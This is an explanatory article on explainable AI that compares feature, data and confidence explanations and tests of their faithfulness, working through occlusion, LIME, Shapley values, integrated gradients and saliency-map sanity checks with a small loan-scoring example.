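# Explaining a Prediction by Its Features, Data and Confidence, and Testing Whether the Explanation Is Faithful to the Model

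## What an explained prediction reports and what makes the report faithful

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning research that tries to show why a model produced a particular output. A machine learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a loan application, and returns an output. Developers set its behaviour by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the function, until its outputs fit a collection of training examples. A person may be able to understand a very small model by reading its parameters, but a large model has billions of them, and someone who read them all would learn almost nothing about why it labelled one photograph as poison oak and another as maple.

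Explanation methods mostly work with a single number rather than the model's full behaviour. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) writes this number as a score s(x) for an input x, where a higher value means stronger support for the output being explained. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, the score may be the probability the model gives to the category it picked, or the logit, the raw number that the model converts into that probability. Explaining the output then means accounting for how high the score is.

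### Three reports beside a score

A system can report which features of the input most influenced its score, which data support the score, and how confident it is. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guidebook chapter for product designers, illustrates all three with an app that identifies plants from photographs. The app might display "poison oak" with the leaf characteristics that led to the label. It might show the most similar pictures of poison oak from its training set next to the most similar pictures of other leaves. Or it might show its confidence by printing "80%" beside the name.

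A feature explanation shows which parts of the input mattered. It is usually a feature attribution, a list of numbers for how much each input feature contributed to one output. Sometimes it is a rationale, a subset of the input (such as a few words of a review) offered as the reason. A data explanation uses training examples to show where the output comes from, but these may be either examples that were responsible for the output or examples that only resemble the input. Confidence is an estimate of how likely the output is to be right, and a system may express it as a probability, a short list of candidate answers or, in the case of a language model, a phrase such as "I think".

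Feature and data reports have the same mathematical form. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes both as functions that assign scores for one output f(x), either to the input features or to the training examples. Researchers also compute them with the same techniques. However, feature attribution varies the input and holds the model fixed, while data attribution varies the training set, which would have produced a different model.

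Feature attribution has received more attention than data attribution. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. About 18% dealt with feature attribution and 2% with data attribution. These figures are rough, since the language model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a sample of 25. The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, about 71% of whom had used feature attribution.

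### One output or the whole model, after training or during it

A local explanation concerns one output, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general. In the plant app, "this is poison oak, 80%" is local. Notices that the app is 80% confident on average, or that three quarters of its training pictures show North American plants, are global. A hiker in Peru can learn from global facts to be careful, but not how the app classified a particular photograph. An app that averages 80% confidence may be 99% confident about one leaf and 40% about the next. Someone who wants to contest a particular decision needs a local explanation.

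Explanations also differ in how they relate to the model's training. A post-hoc explanation is computed for a model trained without any provision for explanation. One post-hoc method, which works on almost any classifier, covers parts of a photograph in turn and records how the score changes. A built-in explanation comes directly from components the model must use to produce its output. A decision tree is the standard example, since each node is a rule and the path through the rules is the computation.

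*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 methods for explaining language-processing models, distinguishes post-hoc explanations, which are produced after the prediction, from built-in ones, which are produced with it. Timing alone is a weak guide, because a language model can write out its reasons together with its answer, and nothing in ordinary training forces the answer to depend on those reasons. A firmer criterion is whether the model has to use the explanation shown to the reader when it makes its prediction.

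*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that developers should build the explanation into training from the start. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) had already argued that a claim to have a built-in explanation needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. Its example is attention, the mechanism by which a neural network weights the parts of its input. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on this.

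### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg's main contribution was to insist on separating two qualities that papers in the field often treated as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model relied on for a given output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Their first example is a text generator that developers train on explanations written by people and then attach to a classifier. The generator learns to produce the sort of reasons a person would give, but nothing in its training ties those reasons to the classifier's computation, so its explanations will tend to be plausible whether or not they are faithful.

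*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested whether the clinical findings that language models cite in support of their answers actually drive those answers. In one case, the terms that drove the answer were heart anomalies, DiGeorge syndrome (a genetic disorder) and hypoparathyroidism (underactivity of the glands that regulate calcium). The model's explanation also cited congenital dysmorphic features (unusual physical features present from birth) and the mother's substance use, but neither affected the answer. A clinician would see nothing odd in the first of these, because unusual facial features are a familiar sign of DiGeorge syndrome. Such mismatches were common. Only 19.2% of the 156 symptoms that models cited drove the answer, and the figure for anatomical findings, the best category, was 31.8% of 170.

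Such errors need not come to light when people use the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a fictional system that highlights parts of a text as its explanation. It highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users soon find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, trust the model more in those cases, and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject both human ratings of an explanation and users' success at a task as evidence of faithfulness. People who could judge by eye whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

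An explanation can also be faithful and look wrong. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses maps that highlight the regions of chest X-rays on which a diagnostic model relied. Some highlighted regions were image edges and laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the patient is which. The maps were accurate, because the model relied on those markers. But they displayed the markers in the same way as cloudy patches in the lung, and only somebody who knew how hospitals make X-rays and what radiologists look for could tell that the markers were a shortcut and the patches a sign of disease. The maps' faithfulness to the model did not guarantee that the highlighted regions were signs of disease.

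Mistaking a persuasive explanation for a faithful one does the most harm when somebody acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation of it. They suggest that this may be worse than any other combination of persuasiveness and faithfulness. Lyu and colleagues point to experiments on reoffending, college admission and credit in which a model used race or gender and an unfaithful explanation hid this from users.

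Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the model's computation, so a critic can generally find inputs for which it doesn't match what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 56% of the 617 papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. Eight of the 34 practitioners had not checked faithfulness or had assumed it.

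### What each report has to agree with

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly to check an explanation against it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers always use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions about faithfulness. The proxies for features, data and confidence also measure agreement with quite different things.

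A feature attribution has to agree with what happens when the input is changed. If it gives a word a large number, removing that word should change the model's score by a correspondingly large amount. Madsen and colleagues require the change in the logit that the attribution predicts to be within a stated tolerance of the change that occurs when the input is altered. Removing a feature means replacing it with a baseline, so they also require that the model met inputs altered in this way during training. A classifier that has never seen a photograph with a grey square in the middle may lower its score because of the square, and the drop is then little evidence of how much the covered part of the image mattered.

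Even with a suitable baseline, an explanation can be tested only if it makes a definite claim. Shanklin and colleagues observe that a rationale can be read in two ways. It may mean that the score depends on the selected words, so removing them should lower the score, or that those words are enough, so keeping only them should preserve it. Comprehensiveness is the formal test of the first reading and sufficiency of the second, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

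A report of responsible training data has to agree with retraining. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define the influence of training example k on the model's behaviour B for a query q as

I(q, k) = E[ B(q; θₖ) − B(q; θ) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, and θₖ for the parameters after changing example k, for instance by deleting it, and retraining. E is an average over the randomness in training. If deleting the example lowers B, the example supported the behaviour. The definition leaves open choices that affect the result, such as how to change the example. On a simple classifier of clothing pictures, Li and colleagues computed the influences exactly and found that deleting an example and giving it extra weight produced different rankings of the same training data.

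A training example that resembles the input or output did not necessarily influence the prediction. The language model that Madsen and colleagues built retrieves the training texts whose internal representations are most similar to that of its output, and they explicitly do not claim that those texts influenced it. Deleting a training example that is nearly identical to the new input can make no difference, because many similar examples remain.

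For confidence there are two candidates. One is accuracy. A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives the usual measure, the expected calibration error:

ECE = E[ | E[Y | p] − p | ]

Here p is the stated confidence, and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The inner term is the share of right answers among those given with confidence p, and the formula averages its distance from p. Calibration is therefore a property of a large batch of answers, not of any single one. It compares stated confidence with how often the answers are right, whereas the tests for features and data compare an explanation with the model.

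The other candidate is the model's own internal uncertainty. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) estimates this by asking a language model the same question many times and counting how many of the new responses contradict the original statement. If 3 of 10 do, the internal confidence is 0.7. On this view, wording is faithful when it matches that number, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time with complete certainty is faithful but badly calibrated. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* uses "faithfulness" differently, to compare the confidence expressed in a single answer with whether that answer was right.

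### A loan model with eight possible inputs

Lending is one field where the law requires a feature report. A creditor in the United States that refuses an application must send the applicant its principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires that these "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues read this as a legal requirement that explanations be faithful.

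Suppose a lender's model takes three yes-or-no features of an applicant: a missed payment, high debt and a new account. These give only eight possible inputs. The model's score, the estimated risk that the applicant will default, is 70% if the applicant has a missed payment, or has both high debt and a new account. Otherwise it is 10%.

| Missed payment | High debt | New account | Default risk |
|---|---|---|---|
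| no | no | no | 10% |
| no | no | yes | 10% |
| no | yes | no | 10% |
| no | yes | yes | 70% |
| yes | no | no | 70% |
| yes | no | yes | 70% |
| yes | yes | no | 70% |
| yes | yes | yes | 70% |

The applicant in need of an explanation is the one in the last row, who has all three features.

The table describes the model completely. No one has such a table for a real system, because each added yes-or-no feature doubles the number of rows, and thirty features give more than a billion. The example also avoids the problem with baselines, because removing a feature means changing a "yes" to a "no", and the result is always another ordinary applicant.

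The 70% is a statement of confidence, and it is calibrated if about 70 of every 100 applicants with that score default. Because five different rows share the score, the model could pass that test even if people with a single missed payment defaulted much less often than people with all three features, as long as the combined default rate was about 70%. A data report would concern the past loans the lender used to build the model, and the lender could test it by leaving some of them out and retraining.

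The feature report is difficult even though the whole rule is visible, because this applicant qualifies for the high score in two ways, through the missed payment alone and through the debt and the new account together. Shanklin and colleagues describe the same difficulty in credit scoring: when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty unchanged. This applicant's risk is 60 percentage points higher than that of somebody with none of the three features, and the rule does not determine how to divide that difference among the missed payment, the debt and the new account.

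## Scoring features by removing them

One way to divide the loan applicant's 60 points among the features is to remove features and measure how the score changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 published methods that work by removing features. Each method specifies what replaces a removed feature, which quantity to measure, and how to summarise the results.

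Let v(S) be the model's score when the features in a set S keep the applicant's values and baseline values replace the others. In the loan example the baseline for every feature is "no", so the eight rows of the table contain every v(S). The score is 10% with no features kept, still 10% with high debt alone, and 70% with all three features. The methods below start from these eight scores but give different answers.

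### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature, leaves the rest in place and records the drop:

aᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

N is the full set of features. Occlusion covers a photograph patch by patch and needs only one extra run of the model per feature.

For the applicant with all three features, occlusion scores each feature 0, because removing any one of them leaves one of the two routes to the 70% score intact. Each zero is accurate, but together they suggest that nothing about the applicant raised the risk. Occlusion gives a feature no credit when the remaining features are enough to produce the same score.

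The reverse procedure starts from an applicant with none of the features and adds a single feature, which gives scores of 60, 0 and 0. The debt and the new account score 0 because they matter only as a pair. Covert and colleagues point out that both procedures miss interactions because they make only one comparison per feature.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, replaces the single comparison with many. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the input as a list of parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels. Their algorithm makes random copies of the input with some parts missing, runs the model on each copy, and weights each copy by how close it is to the original. It then fits a linear model g to the weighted scores by minimising

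Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the model's score for an altered copy z, and z′ lists which parts of the original input x remain in z. D is the distance between z and x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω is a penalty that keeps the explanation short, for example by allowing at most ten words. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

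Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

The loan example has only eight possible copies, so no sampling is needed. If all eight count equally, the best linear fit is

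risk = 10 + 45 × (missed payment) + 15 × (high debt) + 15 × (new account)

With equal weights, each coefficient is the average score of the four rows that have the feature minus the average of the four that lack it. For the missed payment, that is 70 − 25 = 45. Covert and colleagues identify this difference as the Banzhaf value, which generalises a measure of voting power. The fit is poor in places, giving this applicant a risk of 85% rather than 70%.

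Weighting rows by closeness changes the coefficients. If each missing feature cuts a row's weight to a quarter, they become 21.6, 9.6 and 9.6. As the weight concentrates further on the nearest rows, they shrink towards occlusion's zeros. The user chooses σ, and nothing in the model determines the right value. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing LIME's settings can turn a feature's importance from strongly positive to strongly negative. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the fitting procedure also adds uncertainty. Two runs can draw different copies and return different coefficients.

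Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the explanation fits the model's outputs on the sampled copies and showing the user the result.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its players. In an explanation the features are the players and the score is the winnings. The features join one at a time, and each receives whatever the score gains when it joins. The order matters, so the method averages over all orders. Three features have six:

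| Order of joining | Missed payment adds | High debt adds | New account adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| payment, debt, account | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| payment, account, debt | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| debt, payment, account | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| account, payment, debt | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| debt, account, payment | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| account, debt, payment | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| **Average** | **40** | **10** | **10** |

The missed payment earns the 60 points unless both other features come before it. The general formula for d features groups the orders by the set S that precedes feature i:

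φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what i then adds.

The values 40, 10 and 10 sum to the 60-point rise. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and neither occlusion nor the equally weighted fit has it. Shapley values also give equal credit to features that contribute equally whichever other features are present (symmetry), and none to a feature that never changes v (dummy). If two games are added together, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of its values in the two games (additivity). Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties.

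Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, extended this result to a family of explanation methods that includes LIME, and called their version SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They proved that Shapley values are the only attributions in this family that sum with a baseline to the model's prediction, assign zero to absent features, and never decrease when a feature's contribution to the model increases.

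Exact computation needs v for all 2ᵈ sets of features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard it as generally infeasible beyond 20 features, which already means about a million sets. For models made of decision trees, an algorithm called TreeSHAP exploits the tree structure to compute the values quickly. For other models Lundberg and Lee proposed KernelSHAP, which is LIME's regression with no complexity penalty and a particular weight for each copy:

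π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

k is the number of features present, and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the d features. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, which forces the line to match the model at the baseline and at the actual input. In the loan example the other six rows all get a weight of 1/3, so the whole change from 45, 15, 15 to 40, 10, 10 comes from making the line pass through 10% for no features and 70% for all three. With many features, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of the feature sets, so its output is an estimate.

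### Three answers from the same eight numbers

Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, write all three results as a weighted average of what a feature adds to different sets. For the missed payment there are four such additions:

| | Added to nothing | Added to debt | Added to account | Added to both | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | |
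| Occlusion weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal-fit weights | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 45 |
| Shapley weights | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 40 |

All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Occlusion measures how the prediction would change if one fact about this applicant were different. The equally weighted fit compares applicants with and without a feature across all eight combinations. Shapley values divide the rise from 10% to 70% among the features. This is why Sarpong and Commey call the question of which explanation is correct "usually ill-posed".

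The applicant could easily take a share of 40 points to mean that clearing up the missed payment would cut the risk to 30%, when the risk would stay at 70%. Occlusion correctly shows no change, but its three zeros would be useless in a letter that has to list the principal reasons for a refusal.

The weights matter most when features interact, as they do here. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, trained neural networks on artificial data in which only five or six of 20 features carried signal. When the rule behind the data was linear, LIME's ranking of the features had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct ranking, and SHAP's had 0.64. When the rule multiplied features together, the correlations fell to 0.23 and 0.47, and LIME assigned 63% of its total importance to features that were pure noise. Katakam based the "correct" ranking for the interacting data on the gradients of the rule. This is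 one of several definitions of importance and is close to the one behind the paper's own proposed method, so the fall in correlation from linear to interacting data is more informative than the levels.

### What stands in for a missing feature

The calculations so far used "no" as the baseline. Real models rarely have such a natural value for an absent feature, but every removal method has to choose one. The options fall into three groups.

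- A fixed baseline uses the same value every time, such as a grey patch or the average income: v(S) = f(x_S, r), where x_S are the features kept and r is the fixed replacement.
- Draws from the data replace the missing features with those of other people in the dataset and average the scores: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X) ], where X stands for the drawn values.
- Conditional draws use only people who match the applicant on the features in S: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

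The choice changes the loan scores even though the model stays the same. Suppose the lender's records contain all eight kinds of applicant in equal numbers. The average risk is then 47.5%, and if removed features are filled in with draws from these records, the Shapley values are 12.5, 5 and 5. They sum to 22.5 because they now measure how much riskier this applicant is than the average applicant, rather than an applicant with a clean record.

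The last two options differ when features are correlated. Suppose another lender's model uses only debt, and predicts a risk of 70% for applicants with high debt and 10% for the rest. Half of all applicants have high debt, but 90% of those with a new account do. One applicant has both high debt and a new account.

| Replacement for a missing feature | Credit to high debt | Credit to new account |
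|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of "no" | 60 | 0 |
| Draws from all applicants | 30 | 0 |
| Conditional draws | 18 | 12 |

Conditional draws give the new account 12 points even though the model never uses it. Most people with a new account have high debt, so somebody who knows only that the applicant has one would expect a risk of 64% rather than the average 40%. The 12 points measure what the new account reveals about the debt.

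In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same effect in health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Body mass index, which the model did not include, received credit with conditional draws but none with ordinary draws.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and that someone refused a loan wants an explanation that is true to the model. They trained a model on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top-ranked features to their averages. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from ordinary draws. For a linear model this follows almost by definition, since the Shapley value from ordinary draws equals the change in the prediction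 from setting the feature to its average.

A biologist may care more about the process that produced the data than about the model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Scoring with conditional draws identified more of the 40 genes, because it spread credit to the dropped ones. However, they got similar results with ordinary draws and a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

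Ordinary draws better describe what the model relied on, so they are more faithful by this report's definition. Conditional draws can still help an auditor who suspects that a model without access to race is using a stand-in for it. SHAP users may not know which kind of draw their software uses. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional draws, but KernelSHAP treats the features as independent and uses ordinary draws. Covert and colleagues report that ordinary draws are the software's default.

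### Inputs that could not occur

A serious weakness of ordinary draws is that they can create impossible records. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model whose third feature is always the product of the first two. Holding the first two fixed and drawing the third from another record almost always breaks that relation. Likewise, a medical model that takes height, weight and body mass index would have to score people whose index does not match their height and weight.

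A model can behave quite differently on these artificial inputs than on real ones, as it can on a photograph partly covered by a grey square. The attribution averages in this behaviour, so two models that agree on every real person can get different explanations.

Rawal and colleagues say unnatural inputs are one likely reason why methods disagree. They used four methods to explain a single diabetes prediction by a neural network. SHAP treated body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while integrated gradients, a method based on the model's gradients, treated it as evidence for diabetes.

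Drawing the removed features conditionally on the rest avoids impossible combinations of values, but it requires estimating how each set of features depends on the others, and d features form 2ᵈ sets. The explanation then depends on a model of the data as well as on the model under study.

### Objections to Shapley values

Kumar and colleagues see the choice between the two versions as a dilemma with no good solution. Chen and colleagues replied that having two versions is not a flaw, because each is meaningful in its proper setting. Covert and colleagues instead favor conditional draws, arguing that only these are consistent with the rules of probability. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, co-wrote both the Chen and Covert papers, so even they offer no single default.

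Another objection, whichever version is chosen, is that the credit depends on which features the analyst counts. Suppose features A and B have no effect on the expected score separately but raise it by 60 points together. Each gets 30. If we add C, an exact copy of B, and use conditional draws, A adds the 60 points whenever B or C comes before it. This happens in four of the six orders, so A gets 40 and B and C get 10 each, even though the model's scores for real people need not have changed. If B is a protected characteristic and C a harmless-looking copy, two fairness audits of the same model would report different numbers if only one included C. Other researchers have proposed counting only orders in which causes come before their effects. Kumar and colleagues reply that the explanation then depends heavily on what the analyst already knows about the causes.

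They also object to additivity, the property that concerns adding two games together, because it suits models that add their features much better than models that multiply them. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, regardless of its value. With inputs of 1 and 60, for example, each feature receives 30 points.

Another objection is that a Shapley value does not show people how to improve their score. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score equal to 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with x = 1 gets a Shapley value of +2, which looks like a reason to increase x, but any change in x would lower their score. The LendingClub experiment partly answers this objection for linear models, but the example of the loan applicant with a missed payment worth 40 points shows that the answer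 does not extend to models with interactions.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, make the more radical claim that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. They look for the smallest sets of features that guarantee a prediction whatever values the other features take, a strict form of sufficiency. A feature in no such set is irrelevant to the prediction.

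Their example is a classifier with four yes-or-no features that outputs 1 only when feature 1 is "no" and exactly one of the other three is "yes". When all four are "no", the output is 0, and changing feature 1 alone leaves it at 0, so feature 1 is irrelevant to this prediction. But if the missing features are equally likely to take either value, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.17, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.12 that each of the other three gets.

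Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. This happened in about 10% of all combinations of function and input, and an irrelevant feature ranked first in about 0.2%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem can arise with any number of features.

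Defenders can reply that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply and doubts that any meaning given to the numbers could keep them from misleading people who make decisions. But the example has a sensible reading. Learning that feature 1 is "no" doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8, because the output can be 1 only in that case. The 0.17 reflects this effect, averaged over different states of partial knowledge. The dummy property guarantees a zero only for a feature that never changes v(S) for any set S, and feature 1 changes it. So the mathematics is correct, but Marques-Silva and Huang quote a common description of it that is mistaken. It says that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets zero, which is false if it refers to one particular prediction.

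Unlike a list of three numbers, their sets show the loan applicant the two separate routes to the 70% score. The applicant would have to undo both to lower the score. Finding such sets takes a lot of computation because it means reasoning about every possible input. Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge this drawback of their approach.

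## Scoring features by gradients and attention

Removal methods run the model again for every altered input, which takes a lot of computation for images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, contains 150,528 numbers, and occluding them one at a time would take as many runs. If the model is a neural network, anyone who has its parameters can use less computation by calculating how the score responds to every input number at once.

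### The gradient

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per feature:

gradientᵢ = ∂S / ∂xᵢ

S is the model's score. Each slope is the rate at which S changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount and the other features stay fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, computes all the slopes in a single pass from the output back to the input. A saliency map shows the slopes as an image, with the steepest ones brightest. For a linear model S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient consists of the weights w₁ and w₂.

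The gradient describes tiny changes correctly, but it can miss larger ones entirely. Take a model with one feature:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU(z), a standard component of neural networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though this feature alone raised the score from 0 to 1. Researchers call this saturation. A popular variant multiplies the gradient by the input, but here that also gives 2 × 0 = 0.

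### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017. The method averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x̄ to the input x, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x̄ + α(x − x̄) moves from the baseline to the input. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a few dozen points on this line. In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2 and the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

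That equals f(2) − f(0). Like Shapley values, integrated gradients always sum to the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline. Researchers call this property completeness for integrated gradients and efficiency for Shapley values.

In the loan model, let p, d and a stand for the missed payment, the high debt and the new account, each taking any value from 0 ("no") to 1 ("yes"). The formula 10 + 60(p + da − pda) reproduces all eight rows of the table. For the applicant with all three features, the gradient is 0, 0 and 0, the same as the occlusion scores, and integrated gradients gives 40, 10 and 10, the same as the Shapley values. Both matches depend on this way of filling in the values between "no" and "yes".

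The baseline matters as much here as it does for removal methods. If the baseline in the saturation example is 1 instead of 0, integrated gradients returns 0. A feature that equals its baseline also gets 0, whatever the model does with it, because the first factor in the formula is 0. With a black image as the baseline, black pixels always get 0, even if the model recognises a bird by its black feathers.

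### Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation

Grad-CAM explains convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across a picture. Each detector k in the last convolutional layer produces a grid Aᵏ that records how strongly it responded at each position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over that grid to get a weight for the detector, then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

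αₖ = average over positions of ∂S / ∂Aᵏ, and map = ReLU( Σ αₖ Aᵏ )

A detector gets a large weight if a stronger response from it would raise the score for "bird". The final grid is often 7 by 7, so each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The map therefore shows a blurry region rather than an outline when enlarged to full size.

Guided backpropagation produces much sharper pictures. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero each time the calculation passes back through a ReLU, so the result is no longer the gradient of the model's score. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this picture by the Grad-CAM map.

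### Scrambling the model's weights

A saliency map may highlight a bird because the model relied on the bird, or because birds have strong outlines and the method picks out outlines in any photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test to distinguish these two cases. They computed a map for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and computed the map again for the same picture. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a method that describes the model should give a very different map.

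They mainly tested Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and scrambled it in 17 stages from the output to the input. They also tested smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

As more of the network was randomized, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM did not. In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, but the signs of the attributions were not preserved, and the correlation with the original signed values fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible even when the gradient is random.

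In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels so that they had no relation to the images, then trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit, and an analyst who saw only the map might have accepted it. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced very similar maps.

Other work suggests that the altered backward pass is the cause. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that every method that leaves the gradients unchanged during backpropagation responded to scrambling. Deng and colleagues cite a proof that guided backpropagation recovers the input image instead of reflecting how the network decides.

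### Objections to the test

In a note about a preliminary version of this work, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients. They attributed the apparent similarity of its maps partly to ignoring the signs of the scores. Scores of +5 and −5 look the same in a map of absolute values, though they mean opposite things.

A method can also fail the test because of the task. In a picture of a single digit on an empty background, the digit is the only thing worth highlighting, and a random network may well respond to it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks with known right answers. In one, they pasted two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one fixed group of categories. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network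 and both pictures for the random one. It had failed the original test but passed this one, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test is too weak to choose between methods.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that a useless map can get an excellent score on these tests. A map scores better the more it changes when the model's weights are scrambled, and two maps of random noise differ about as much as maps can. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which helps them pass.

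Binder and colleagues also found that scrambling the upper layers leaves much of a network's behaviour intact. When they scrambled one layer of ResNet-34, which has skip connections that carry signals around a layer unchanged, its scores for the 1,000 categories still correlated strongly with the originals. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same. In their occlusion tests, which blurred the highlighted regions and measured how far the score fell, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of the scrambling result.

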